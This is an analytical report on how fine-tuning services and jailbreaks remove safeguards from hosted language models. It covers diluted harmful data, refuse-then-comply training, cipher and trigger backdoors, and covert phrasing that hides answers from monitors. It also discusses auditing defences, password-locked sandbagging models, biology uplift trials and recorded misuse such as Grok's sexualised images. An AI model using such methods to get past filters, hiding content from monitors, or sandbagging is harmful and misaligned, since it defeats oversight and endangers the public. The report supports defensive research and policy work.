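The original model refused nine times out of ten. But when the researchers made it start some other way, it gave a harmful answer 87% of the time, so it had the knowledge all along. (The columns do not combine exactly into the overall figures, probably because a forced opening differs from one the model would choose.)

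Training a model to agree to requests mainly changes the opening of its answers, so the provider can defend against this by having the original model write the first sentence and the fine-tuned model continue from there. When the original model wrote the first 15 tokens, the success of two older attacks fell by 71% on average. The defence did little against a model trained to refuse and then answer anyway, because a refusal from the original model matched the opening that the fine-tuned model had been trained to write.

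### What moderation stopped

By 2025, the easy attacks no longer worked on OpenAI's newer models. Kazdan and colleagues tried several on GPT-4o. OpenAI blocked the openly harmful dataset. A model trained to begin its responses by agreeing answered 6% of harmful requests, and one trained to adopt an obedient persona answered 1.3%, both less than the 8.6% that GPT-4o answered without any extra training. The researchers suspect that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones.

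Older models remained vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to recreate the 2023 obedient-persona attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one test, the fine-tuned model complied with 84% of harmful requests when given the persona's system prompt and 10% when given an ordinary one.

Some attackers meanwhile learned to hide the harmful material. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how Halawi and colleagues used harmless text to teach GPT-4 a cipher, then trained it on harmful answers written in that cipher. The attack got past four kinds of defence: screening of the training data, added safety examples, tests of the finished model, and filters on its answers. The model still refused harmful requests in plain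 English, so it showed few problems on a standard safety test.

### Attacks on moderated services

Three later attacks were cheaper or produced more harmful models. The first came from FAR.AI, the nonprofit that later built the jailbreak leaderboard. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful answers paired with a jailbreak, so that each model learned to comply with requests that used that jailbreak. They attacked the strongest models that customers could fine-tune at the time, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and, through Amazon, Claude 3 Haiku.

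OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, so the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples with harmless ones. The mixture consistently passed screening when about 2% of it was harmful. Google's service did not screen the data. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours.

GPT-4o mini then graded the answers to 60 harmful prompts from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (specific and convincing). GPT-4o scored about 0.35 when trained on the harmful examples alone. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning brought models to 0.8 or more. Several strong jailbreaks that need no training scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Fine-tuning therefore let an attacker achieve much more than prompting alone.

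Jailbreak-tuning also reduced the model's abilities less than many jailbreaks do. On a broad test of academic knowledge, three of the four OpenAI models scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, while the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored lower. The harmfulness grades are weaker evidence of ability. The grader judged whether an answer was specific and convincing, not whether it was correct, so a model could score 1 with confident instructions that would fail.

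Because Google did not screen the fine-tuning data, the researchers could estimate the effect of screening by comparing their diluted data with entirely harmful data. The entirely harmful data made Gemini 1.5 Flash around 50 percentage points more harmful than the diluted data did. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points, because the diluted attack already worked so well. A filter that forces attackers to dilute their data can therefore hinder attacks on one model substantially but attacks on its successor only slightly.

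Murphy and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks that worked best as prompts tended to work best in fine-tuning. A developer could therefore use cheap prompt tests to decide which fine-tuning attacks to guard against first.

The second attack trained models to refuse and then comply, as in the Llama experiment. The ICLR conference version of *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 57% against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude Haiku, compared with 8.6% and 1.3% on the same requests before fine-tuning. The team used 1,000 training examples and paid about $85 for the OpenAI job.

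The training data contained no harmful answers. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 10.2% of it, but also flagged 9.8% of the harmless dataset the researchers started from. A filter strict enough to reject the attack data for its flag rate would also have rejected the harmless dataset. OpenAI paid the team a $2,000 bounty for reporting the problem, and Anthropic acknowledged it as a vulnerability.

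*Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, October 2025) describes an attack meant to survive strict screening. The attack disguises the harmful examples and teaches the model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret trigger. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 as the filter, 79% of the disguised examples got through, compared with less than 2% of the same material undisguised.

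The researchers found that a single flagged example could lead OpenAI's service to reject a whole job, but their final datasets of about 500 examples all passed. The altered versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller variants gave severely harmful answers to 96% to 99% of requests with the trigger and about 2% without it. The models' scores on a school science test did not change. Each job took five to ten minutes and cost about $6.

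| Attack | Models | Training data | Cost per job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning (Murphy and colleagues) | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models | 100 harmful examples, about 2% of the total | About $50 | Harmfulness score of 0.8 or more out of 1 |
| Refuse, then comply (Kazdan and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku | 1,000 examples without harmful answers | About $85 for GPT-4o | 57% and 72% of requests |
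| Disguised data with a trigger (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller variants | About 500 disguised examples | About $6 | 96% to 99% of requests, with five tries each |

The last two results may be closer than they look. Li and colleagues gave the model five tries at each request and counted a success if any answer was severely harmful. If each try had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 97% of the time. The success rate per try could therefore be close to the 57% that Kazdan's team found on GPT-4o. But five tries take an attacker little effort, so Li's higher figure better indicates what a determined person could get.

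A fine-tuning service can also help someone attack a model they have not altered. The survey describes a method called Fun-tuning, which uses the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the customer's examples) to improve prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in text that a model reads, such as a web page. The loss shows an attacker whether they are making progress, much as token probabilities do.

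### The limits of checking one example at a time

A stronger model can often recognise or even decode ciphers, so better filters could stop some of these attacks. But Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that no filter can be sufficient if it judges each training example, or each answer, by itself. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and Davies later led the work on boundary point attacks.

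Their argument depends on two assumptions. First, a provider allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text. For example, a moderator may ask a model to classify a threatening message, and a provider would not want to forbid that. Second, a model can word the same harmless reply in several equally natural ways.

A customer can then train the model to choose its wording according to a secret code. If four phrasings of a reply stand for the options A, B, C and D, each reply carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of hidden information, enough to answer one multiple-choice question. To a reader, the reply is an ordinary sentence that the model might well have written before the training. No single example is harmful or even odd, so a filter that checks each one alone could block them only by blocking normal use too.

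The proof by Glukhov and colleagues had to assume that a model can write reliably in a code, and a customer can use fine-tuning to teach it to do so.

Davies and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright theft. They also built two monitors, one to detect violations of OpenAI's rules and one to detect anything suspicious. The table shows the share of explosives questions that each fine-tuned model answered correctly. Blocked answers count as failures.

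| Attack | No monitor | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden wording, first version | 98% | 97% |
| Hidden wording, second version | 98% | 82% |
| Cipher | 62% | 16% |
| Code hidden in verse | 90% | 34% |

The monitors caught much of the older, coded traffic but almost none of the first hidden-wording attack. Both hidden-wording attacks also worked when the training data contained only everyday questions and no harmful text, though they scored somewhat lower on most tests.

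These scores are a poor measure of how much dangerous knowledge an attacker could extract. The explosives test had only 61 questions, and the researchers kept only questions that several models answered the same way. GPT-4o could therefore already answer most of them, and the training taught it to give those answers covertly. The researchers also had an answer key for the training questions, which a novice would not have.

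Choosing among four options is also much easier than explaining a procedure. Davies and colleagues outlined a way to spell out free text one letter at a time but did not test it. A page of instructions has perhaps 3,000 characters, so it would take about 3,000 replies, each to a nearly identical request. A provider that looked at the account as a whole might notice the pattern. They also say their attack isn't the most practical one.

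Their result does not rule out defences that examine many training examples together, or that examine the fine-tuned model instead of its data. They did make the first kind harder by showing that GPT-4o mini could learn nine different phrasings for each option with little loss of accuracy, which makes the pattern less obvious in a sample. But this experiment used one small model, and their theoretical argument covers only checks that look at one example at a time.

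### Auditing the altered model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini tried the broader approach by giving an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent could read training examples, query both models, run a standard set of harmful requests and write code. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would run this audit before releasing the fine-tuned model, so an attacker whose job failed would not receive the model.

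The agent can adapt its tests to the data, which is its main advantage over a fixed safety test. When it found a cipher in the training examples, it worked out the cipher, used it to write a harmful question and decoded the reply. A fixed test in plain English would have missed the problem.

The researchers tested the auditing agent on eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuned models, auditing each model 20 times. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught 23.1% when it read the training data without questioning the models, and 1.4% when it questioned the models without seeing the data.

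The 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Even if 1% is right, false alarms could outnumber real ones on a large service. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs and ten were malicious, the agent would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. People could manage to review that many flagged jobs, but there would be too many false alarms for automatic bans.

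Some of the agent's alarms about harmless fine-tuning jobs were partly justified. One model trained on a low-resource language sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers to them weren't very useful. Because innocent training can weaken refusals, the agent cannot always tell a careless customer from a malicious one. The provider may want to withhold the model in either case.

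A simpler audit, which used only the training data and questions to both models, cost about $1 but caught only 20.3% of attacks at the same false alarm rate. Having another agent review ten of these audits raised the figure to 50.7%, presumably at ten or more times the cost. That is still affordable next to the researchers' average fine-tuning job, which cost $120, so cost alone doesn't explain why a provider would skip the audits.

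If the agent misses an attacker 44% of the time, the attacker needs only two or three attempts on average, which is little money at $50 a job. However, each failure may also lose the attacker an account, and a provider can make accounts much harder to replace than $50. The 44% is also an average, and the miss rate varies widely between attacks. The agent had most trouble with an attack that passes on a misaligned model's traits through lists of numbers that look meaningless. The tests did not include the hidden-wording attack, although testing it would have been the most direct reply to Davies and colleagues.

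Newer methods look inside the model, which a provider can do because it holds the weights. Two papers report scores for how well their methods separate harmful from harmless training, with 1 being perfect. *CANARY* (2026) exaggerates the differences between the original model's predictions and the altered model's. It scored 1.000 across four model architectures when 1% of the training data was harmful, less than the 2% Murphy's team used. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) examines how training changed the weights. It scored 0.995 when 5% of the data was harmful, and 0.998 at telling models trained to comply from models trained to refuse the same requests.

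These numbers are much better than the auditing agent's, but they come from different attacks and models, so they don't show that either method would have caught the same eight attacks. An attacker who knew about the detector could also look for training data that leaves less of a trace. Still, the methods show that the argument against filtering examples one by one doesn't rule out other ways of defending a fine-tuning service.

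*Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of ways to enforce rules on AI systems, points out that customers also cannot change the controls around the model. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it promised to run continuous automated safety tests on the altered models and monitor their use (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). The later attacks succeeded despite whatever controls OpenAI then had in place, but they did not have to get past the layered biological classifiers that now protect its leading models, which would be much harder.

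### What customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to start jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's published timeline.

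Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, the retirement date is January 14, 2027. Someone who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last possible day would normally be able to use the result for about a week.

OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less. The company wrote in an email to developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

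The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's best models. As of April 2026, OpenAI did not offer its GPT-5 family for self-service tuning. The following month, a customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only variants of GPT-4.1 and the small reasoning model o4-mini were available.

Some fine-tuning of OpenAI's models will continue after OpenAI ends its own service, because Microsoft also offers it through its cloud. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was generally available but "gated", so customers need approval. In this kind of training, the customer supplies a way of scoring the model's answers instead of a set of answers to imitate. Microsoft already offered it for o4-mini from more than 13 regions. It also extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers,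 according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

Google has expanded access to fine-tuning, while OpenAI has reduced it. In spring 2026, when a customer asked on Google's forum *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, customers could still tune only the previous generation. Over the summer, Google added tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite in preview. On November 20, it made ordinary supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon two days earlier, so customers can now tune a model one generation behind its newest.

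Sawers reported in May that Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Claude through its Bedrock service. The Claude model in the published attacks, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from 2024.

Cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models for customers, as Microsoft does with models from Mistral and others. These services can screen training data and keep records, but a customer they turn away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. Murphy and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on data-centre chips to alter each of the small open-weight models they tested. Screening by a hosting company therefore protects much less when the weights are public.

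### Fine-tuning compared with other forms of access

Fine-tuning is the clearest case so far in which the form of access changes what an attacker can do. Fabricating earlier turns of a conversation through an API helped attackers, but many of their requests still failed. Several models that complied with only some requests under strong typed jailbreaks complied with nearly all of them after fine-tuning, often with little loss of ability. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, chat users can't reproduce its effect by pasting in text, as they can with a jailbreak that someone else found through an API.

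The risk that customers will remove safeguards through fine-tuning is a reason to restrict fine-tuning, but a weak reason to withhold an ordinary API. OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service while continuing to sell ordinary API access. A developer can also limit fine-tuning to customers it has checked, as Microsoft does with GPT-5, or audit each fine-tuned model before releasing it. Such checks are more practical for fine-tuning than for chat because the provider has the whole dataset in advance and the customer can wait an hour for the result.

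The amount of misuse a fine-tuning restriction prevents depends on which models customers could tune without it. In late 2026, closing the fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 would probably do little to hinder a capable attacker, who could instead download DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model with weak built-in safeguards. It would still remove a cheap option for people who can't run a large model themselves.

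Recent models deserve more concern, but the evidence on them is thin. The main attacks on hosted services all used supervised training, so they don't show whether someone could remove GPT-5's refusals through Microsoft's scoring-based method. Gemini 3.8 Flash is closer to the models in those experiments because Google makes supervised tuning for it generally available to customers. Google did not screen training data when Murphy's team tested its service in 2025. If that is still so, an attacker would not need to mix the harmful examples with harmless ones, and any protection would have to come from the model's resistance to retraining and the filters around it.

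## How much capability each form of access yields

A model that agrees to help with a harmful task may still do it badly. Most of the jailbreak and fine-tuning experiments measured whether a model would answer, and many of their judges graded how convincing an answer looked, not whether it was correct. Comparing forms of access also requires assessing the quality of the help. A chat product could refuse more often than an API and still give better help when it agrees, because it comes with search and other tools.

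### Getting a model to do its best

Researchers call getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task "capability elicitation". Better prompts can help, such as ones that ask the model to check its own answer. Tools can help too, especially web search and a computer for running code. A user can also sample many answers and keep the best, which works when right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. Someone who can train the model can make it better at the task itself.

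Chat users can do most of this if the product supplies tools, though sampling many answers is much easier through an API. Training requires a fine-tuning service or open weights.

The gains from prompting can be small. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results for ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 since-patched security flaws in a JavaScript engine for a maximum score of 16. In one version of the test, software reminded the model to keep working if it stopped early and to finish when its budget ran low. Opus 4.8 scored 5.45 with these reminders and 5.02 without them, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.17 with them and 3.37 without. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that was not publicly available, scored 9.55 without reminders, so access to a better model raised the score far more than this kind of prompting did.

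### The jailbreak tax

Getting past a model's refusals can make its answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Because it is hard to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, they made models refuse biology and mathematics questions with known answers, then jailbroke them. They defined the jailbreak tax as

(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy.

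The original accuracy is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. The jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so the tax measures answer quality separately from the attack's success rate.

Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 94% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Under an attack in which a second model kept rewording the request, it lost 91% of that accuracy, so only about 8% of its answers were right. Another attack, which filled the prompt with examples of the model complying, reduced accuracy only slightly but worked less than 20% of the time on a set of biology questions. Fine-tuning also largely preserved the model's abilities. An attack's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. Two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got answers more than 99% of the time, yet jailbreaks reduced that model's accuracy by up to 26%.

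These results suggested that a chat user with a typed jailbreak would often get a much weaker model than a fine-tuning customer. The difference has since narrowed. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. They combined each jailbreak with ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort.

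This is partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. Nikolić's team had found no such advantage for larger models, but it tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 with mostly different attacks.

Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy under the boundary point attack, which automatically searches for text that gets past a classifier. In a separate check with 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack evaded Anthropic's classifiers 92% to 100% of the time on the three models they protected. If the same text worked in a chat product, a user who pasted it there would get nearly all of the model's capability.

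Most of the other jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers, so the 7.7% average loss includes many attacks that would fail in practice. The loss was also larger on harder questions, averaging 21.8% across all the models on those that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a longer task using tools, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore recall facts almost as well as usual but be much less reliable over a long project. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on any loss of ability unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

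### What training recovers that prompts may miss

A model may have an ability that no known prompt brings out. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

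Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training was less reliable when the researchers had no good examples and could only reward correct answers. It recovered most of the coding ability but did poorly on mathematics when the locked model was too weak to produce correct solutions to reward.

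Researchers later found other ways to unlock such models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested 11 locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and matched fine-tuning by altering the models' internal activity, without retraining. In locked models released by another team, the method recovered 94% and 99% of the lost performance in two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B. This method requires control of the model's internals, which neither a chat product nor an ordinary API provides. Prefill, which some APIs have offered, also recovers part of the hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

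In these experiments, researchers hid abilities on purpose. A company that sells a coding assistant wants customers to get its full coding ability with an ordinary request, so chat users probably miss little of it. The results matter more for abilities that a developer has tried to suppress, such as knowledge of dangerous biology. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their method does not measure what tools or further training could add to a model.

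### The worst case for open weights

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much capability further training could add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

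The biology training made a large difference, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser better. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored higher than the human experts. But the retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. In outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3.

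The hacking training added little, and browsing rarely helped. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. No version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

Repeated sampling would have helped more, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software could fail that many times unnoticed, but on someone else's live network they would probably attract attention. Few people would make hundreds of attempts at every step by hand in a chat window, so this is one way an API or open weights can yield more than a simple chat product.

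According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningfully more help to create known threats than they could get elsewhere. The conclusion applies to a 2025 model, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. The researchers also used fairly simple tools and did not retrain the rival open models they compared with OpenAI's.

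Testing the model after hostile training is still much more informative than testing only the version the developer releases. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch off an open model's external filters, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

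### One model with safeguards on and off

A hosted model may be able to do far more than a user can get it to do. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor on cybersecurity tasks with and without the classifiers that block cyber misuse. In CyberGym, a model tries to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software from brief descriptions. In another test, it tries to turn crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

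| Test | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Opus 4.7, safeguards off | Opus 4.7, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: vulnerability reproduced on the first try | 78.8% | 1.0% | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Firefox: full working exploit | 8.8% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 reproduced vulnerabilities better than Opus 4.7 with the safeguards off, but worse with them on. An ordinary user could therefore get less help with this task from the more capable model.

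The safeguards had a weaker effect on OSS-Fuzz, a test in which the model has to find an unknown flaw and begin to exploit it. Opus 4.8 reached the second of five levels of success on 18.1% of targets with the safeguards off and 4.9% with them on. It almost never got further in either case.

These tests did not measure how well the classifiers withstand attempts to bypass them, so a skilled attacker might score much higher than 1.0% on CyberGym. Security professionals with a suitable purpose can also apply for an exemption from the blocks.

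These classifiers had a far larger effect than Claude.ai's system prompt, which raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 97.98% to 99.17% in a separate test. The system card also notes that safeguards often vary by model, tool or app.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials measure how much a person gains from a model by comparing people who have access to it with people who have only other resources. Model scores do not measure this gain. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that two early trials with models from 2023, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by the research organisation RAND, found no statistically significant benefit for planning biological attacks.

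Four trials published in 2026 tested newer models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had people with limited scientific training plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The smallest trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with one of two open-weight models.

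| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Models and internet, or internet alone | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the core tasks | Leading models with safety classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Models and internet, or internet alone | Accuracy of over 17% with models and about 5% without | Several public models with safeguards |
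| Gupta and colleagues | People with limited scientific training | A model, or public tools such as internet search | Confirmed uplift only for radiological attacks | A pre-release model |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Beam, or the existing model Kimi K3 | 9 of 10 with Beam and 8 of 10 with Kimi scored zero | A pre-launch version of Beam, and Kimi K3 |

The laboratory trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and the researchers calculated that a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through most of the procedures. The models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3%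 without.

In the computer-based trial, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a large gain of a little more than threefold. Zhang's team described novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with models also did better than experts, who had used the internet but no AI, on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered.

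The two trials had different results partly because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. The laboratory participants needed manual skill and had to judge by eye whether their cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a novice could not easily tell that they were wrong.

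Novices also failed to use the models' full capability. In Zhang's trial, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, the models alone scored 0.492 and novices using them scored 0.253. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined pictures of their cells or equipment.

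None of the trials compared a chat product with an API. In the laboratory and computer-based trials, participants mostly typed questions and read answers, so they resembled chat users more than programmers. Not knowing what to ask or when to distrust an answer held them back, and API access alone would not solve either problem. Withholding an API would therefore probably make little direct difference to a beginner attempting biological misuse, unless someone else had used it to build software that wrote better questions for them.

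The trials also provide little evidence about how well a public product's safeguards work. The laboratory trial removed one of the most important layers of safeguards, so its participants may have had more help than an ordinary user would get. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. But they were answering benchmark questions, many of which a model might reasonably treat as ordinary science, so this result does not show that they could have got the same models to help openly with a weapon.

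Gupta's team distinguished help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. Reviewers rated instructions in some of the plans written with the model as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material advantage over public tools only for radiological attacks. They used the findings to decide on safeguards before release, so the results do not describe what customers could get afterwards. The Beam trial was too small to produce statistically significant results. It also could not show how much either model added to an internet search, because both groups had a model.

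The laboratory and computer-based trials used models from 2025, which are much less capable than those available in late 2026. The trials also tested novices. People with some university training in biology may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and spot more of the models' mistakes.

### Agents inside chat products

An agent can do much of the work that the novices found difficult. It is a model that carries out a series of steps with tools, checking the results as it goes. Subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude now include coding agents and research tools that search the web and write long reports. A bare API call returns an answer or a request to use a tool, and the customer's own software has to do the rest unless they use tools that the developer hosts.

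A chat product that can search the web can be more capable than the model by itself. Wallace's team tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently runs on the open-weight model DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing could add to R1. Zhang's participants had a similar tool, Gemini Deep Research, which could search the web and write a detailed report.

OpenAI's own ratings also show that a chat product can be more capable than direct model access. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a feature of its chat product, as having High capability in biology. It had rated o3, which customers could use through the API, below High, and it rated gpt-oss below High even after the hostile training. ChatGPT Agent also used a newer model than o3, so its tools may explain only part of the difference.

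A skilled programmer can still get more from an API than from most finished products. They can run many attempts in parallel, add specialist software and divide a task among several copies of a model. Wallace's team cited earlier hacking research in which dividing tasks this way improved results. A beginner gets more from a subscription, which provides an agent they could not have built. Withholding the API therefore takes more capability away from experts than from novices, although OpenAI's biology threshold concerns novices.

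A developer could make its chat product less capable by leaving out agents, but it would lose many of the customers who pay for them. If it keeps the agents, it has to rely mainly on refusals, classifiers and monitoring to limit what they do.

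## Recorded misuse, by route of access

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Most of the cases involve ChatGPT, Claude's apps or the coding agent Claude Code, all of which a developer could keep offering if it closed its API. The main exceptions involve stolen API keys. These reports can't show which route is safest, because developers see far more of what happens in their own products than in their customers' software.

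### Consumer accounts

OpenAI described at least 13 operations between February and October 2026, excluding the distillation campaign in its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. All of them used ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a Cambodian scam ring, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake think tank. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) covers the last two, one Russian and one Iranian.

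Only one of the seven February cases also involved an API customer. A group very likely based in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. It used ChatGPT to write advertisements that directed men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, staff used ChatGPT alongside software that called OpenAI's API, and pressed victims for larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and the API customer. Without the API, the group would have needed another model for its automated messages, but its staff could have continued using chat accounts.

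Influence operations often need little text. One prompt from an account linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, produced seven short posts, six of which later appeared on X under different names. One was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views. Another was posted by an account with 827 followers and got 57. The operators lacked readers, and limiting their access to the model would have done little to change that.

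People also use chat accounts to write malware. OpenAI (2025) banned several accounts that it linked to a Russian-speaking operator working on programs that steal login details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian attacker who used free Claude.ai accounts to build spyware for use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it was less reliable when the attacker split the work across several sessions into small tasks that each looked like ordinary web development. Glukhov and colleagues had already described this weakness in theory.

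### The Grok images

People misused Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, through the consumer product itself. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, under the original pictures. The users didn't need a jailbreak or API access because the product did what they asked.

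The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The misuse was noticeable without a monitoring system because victims could see the pictures in replies to their own posts. On January 9, X limited the image feature to paying subscribers, but reporters could still make such images in Grok's separate app. Several days later, after regulators in several countries had intervened, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

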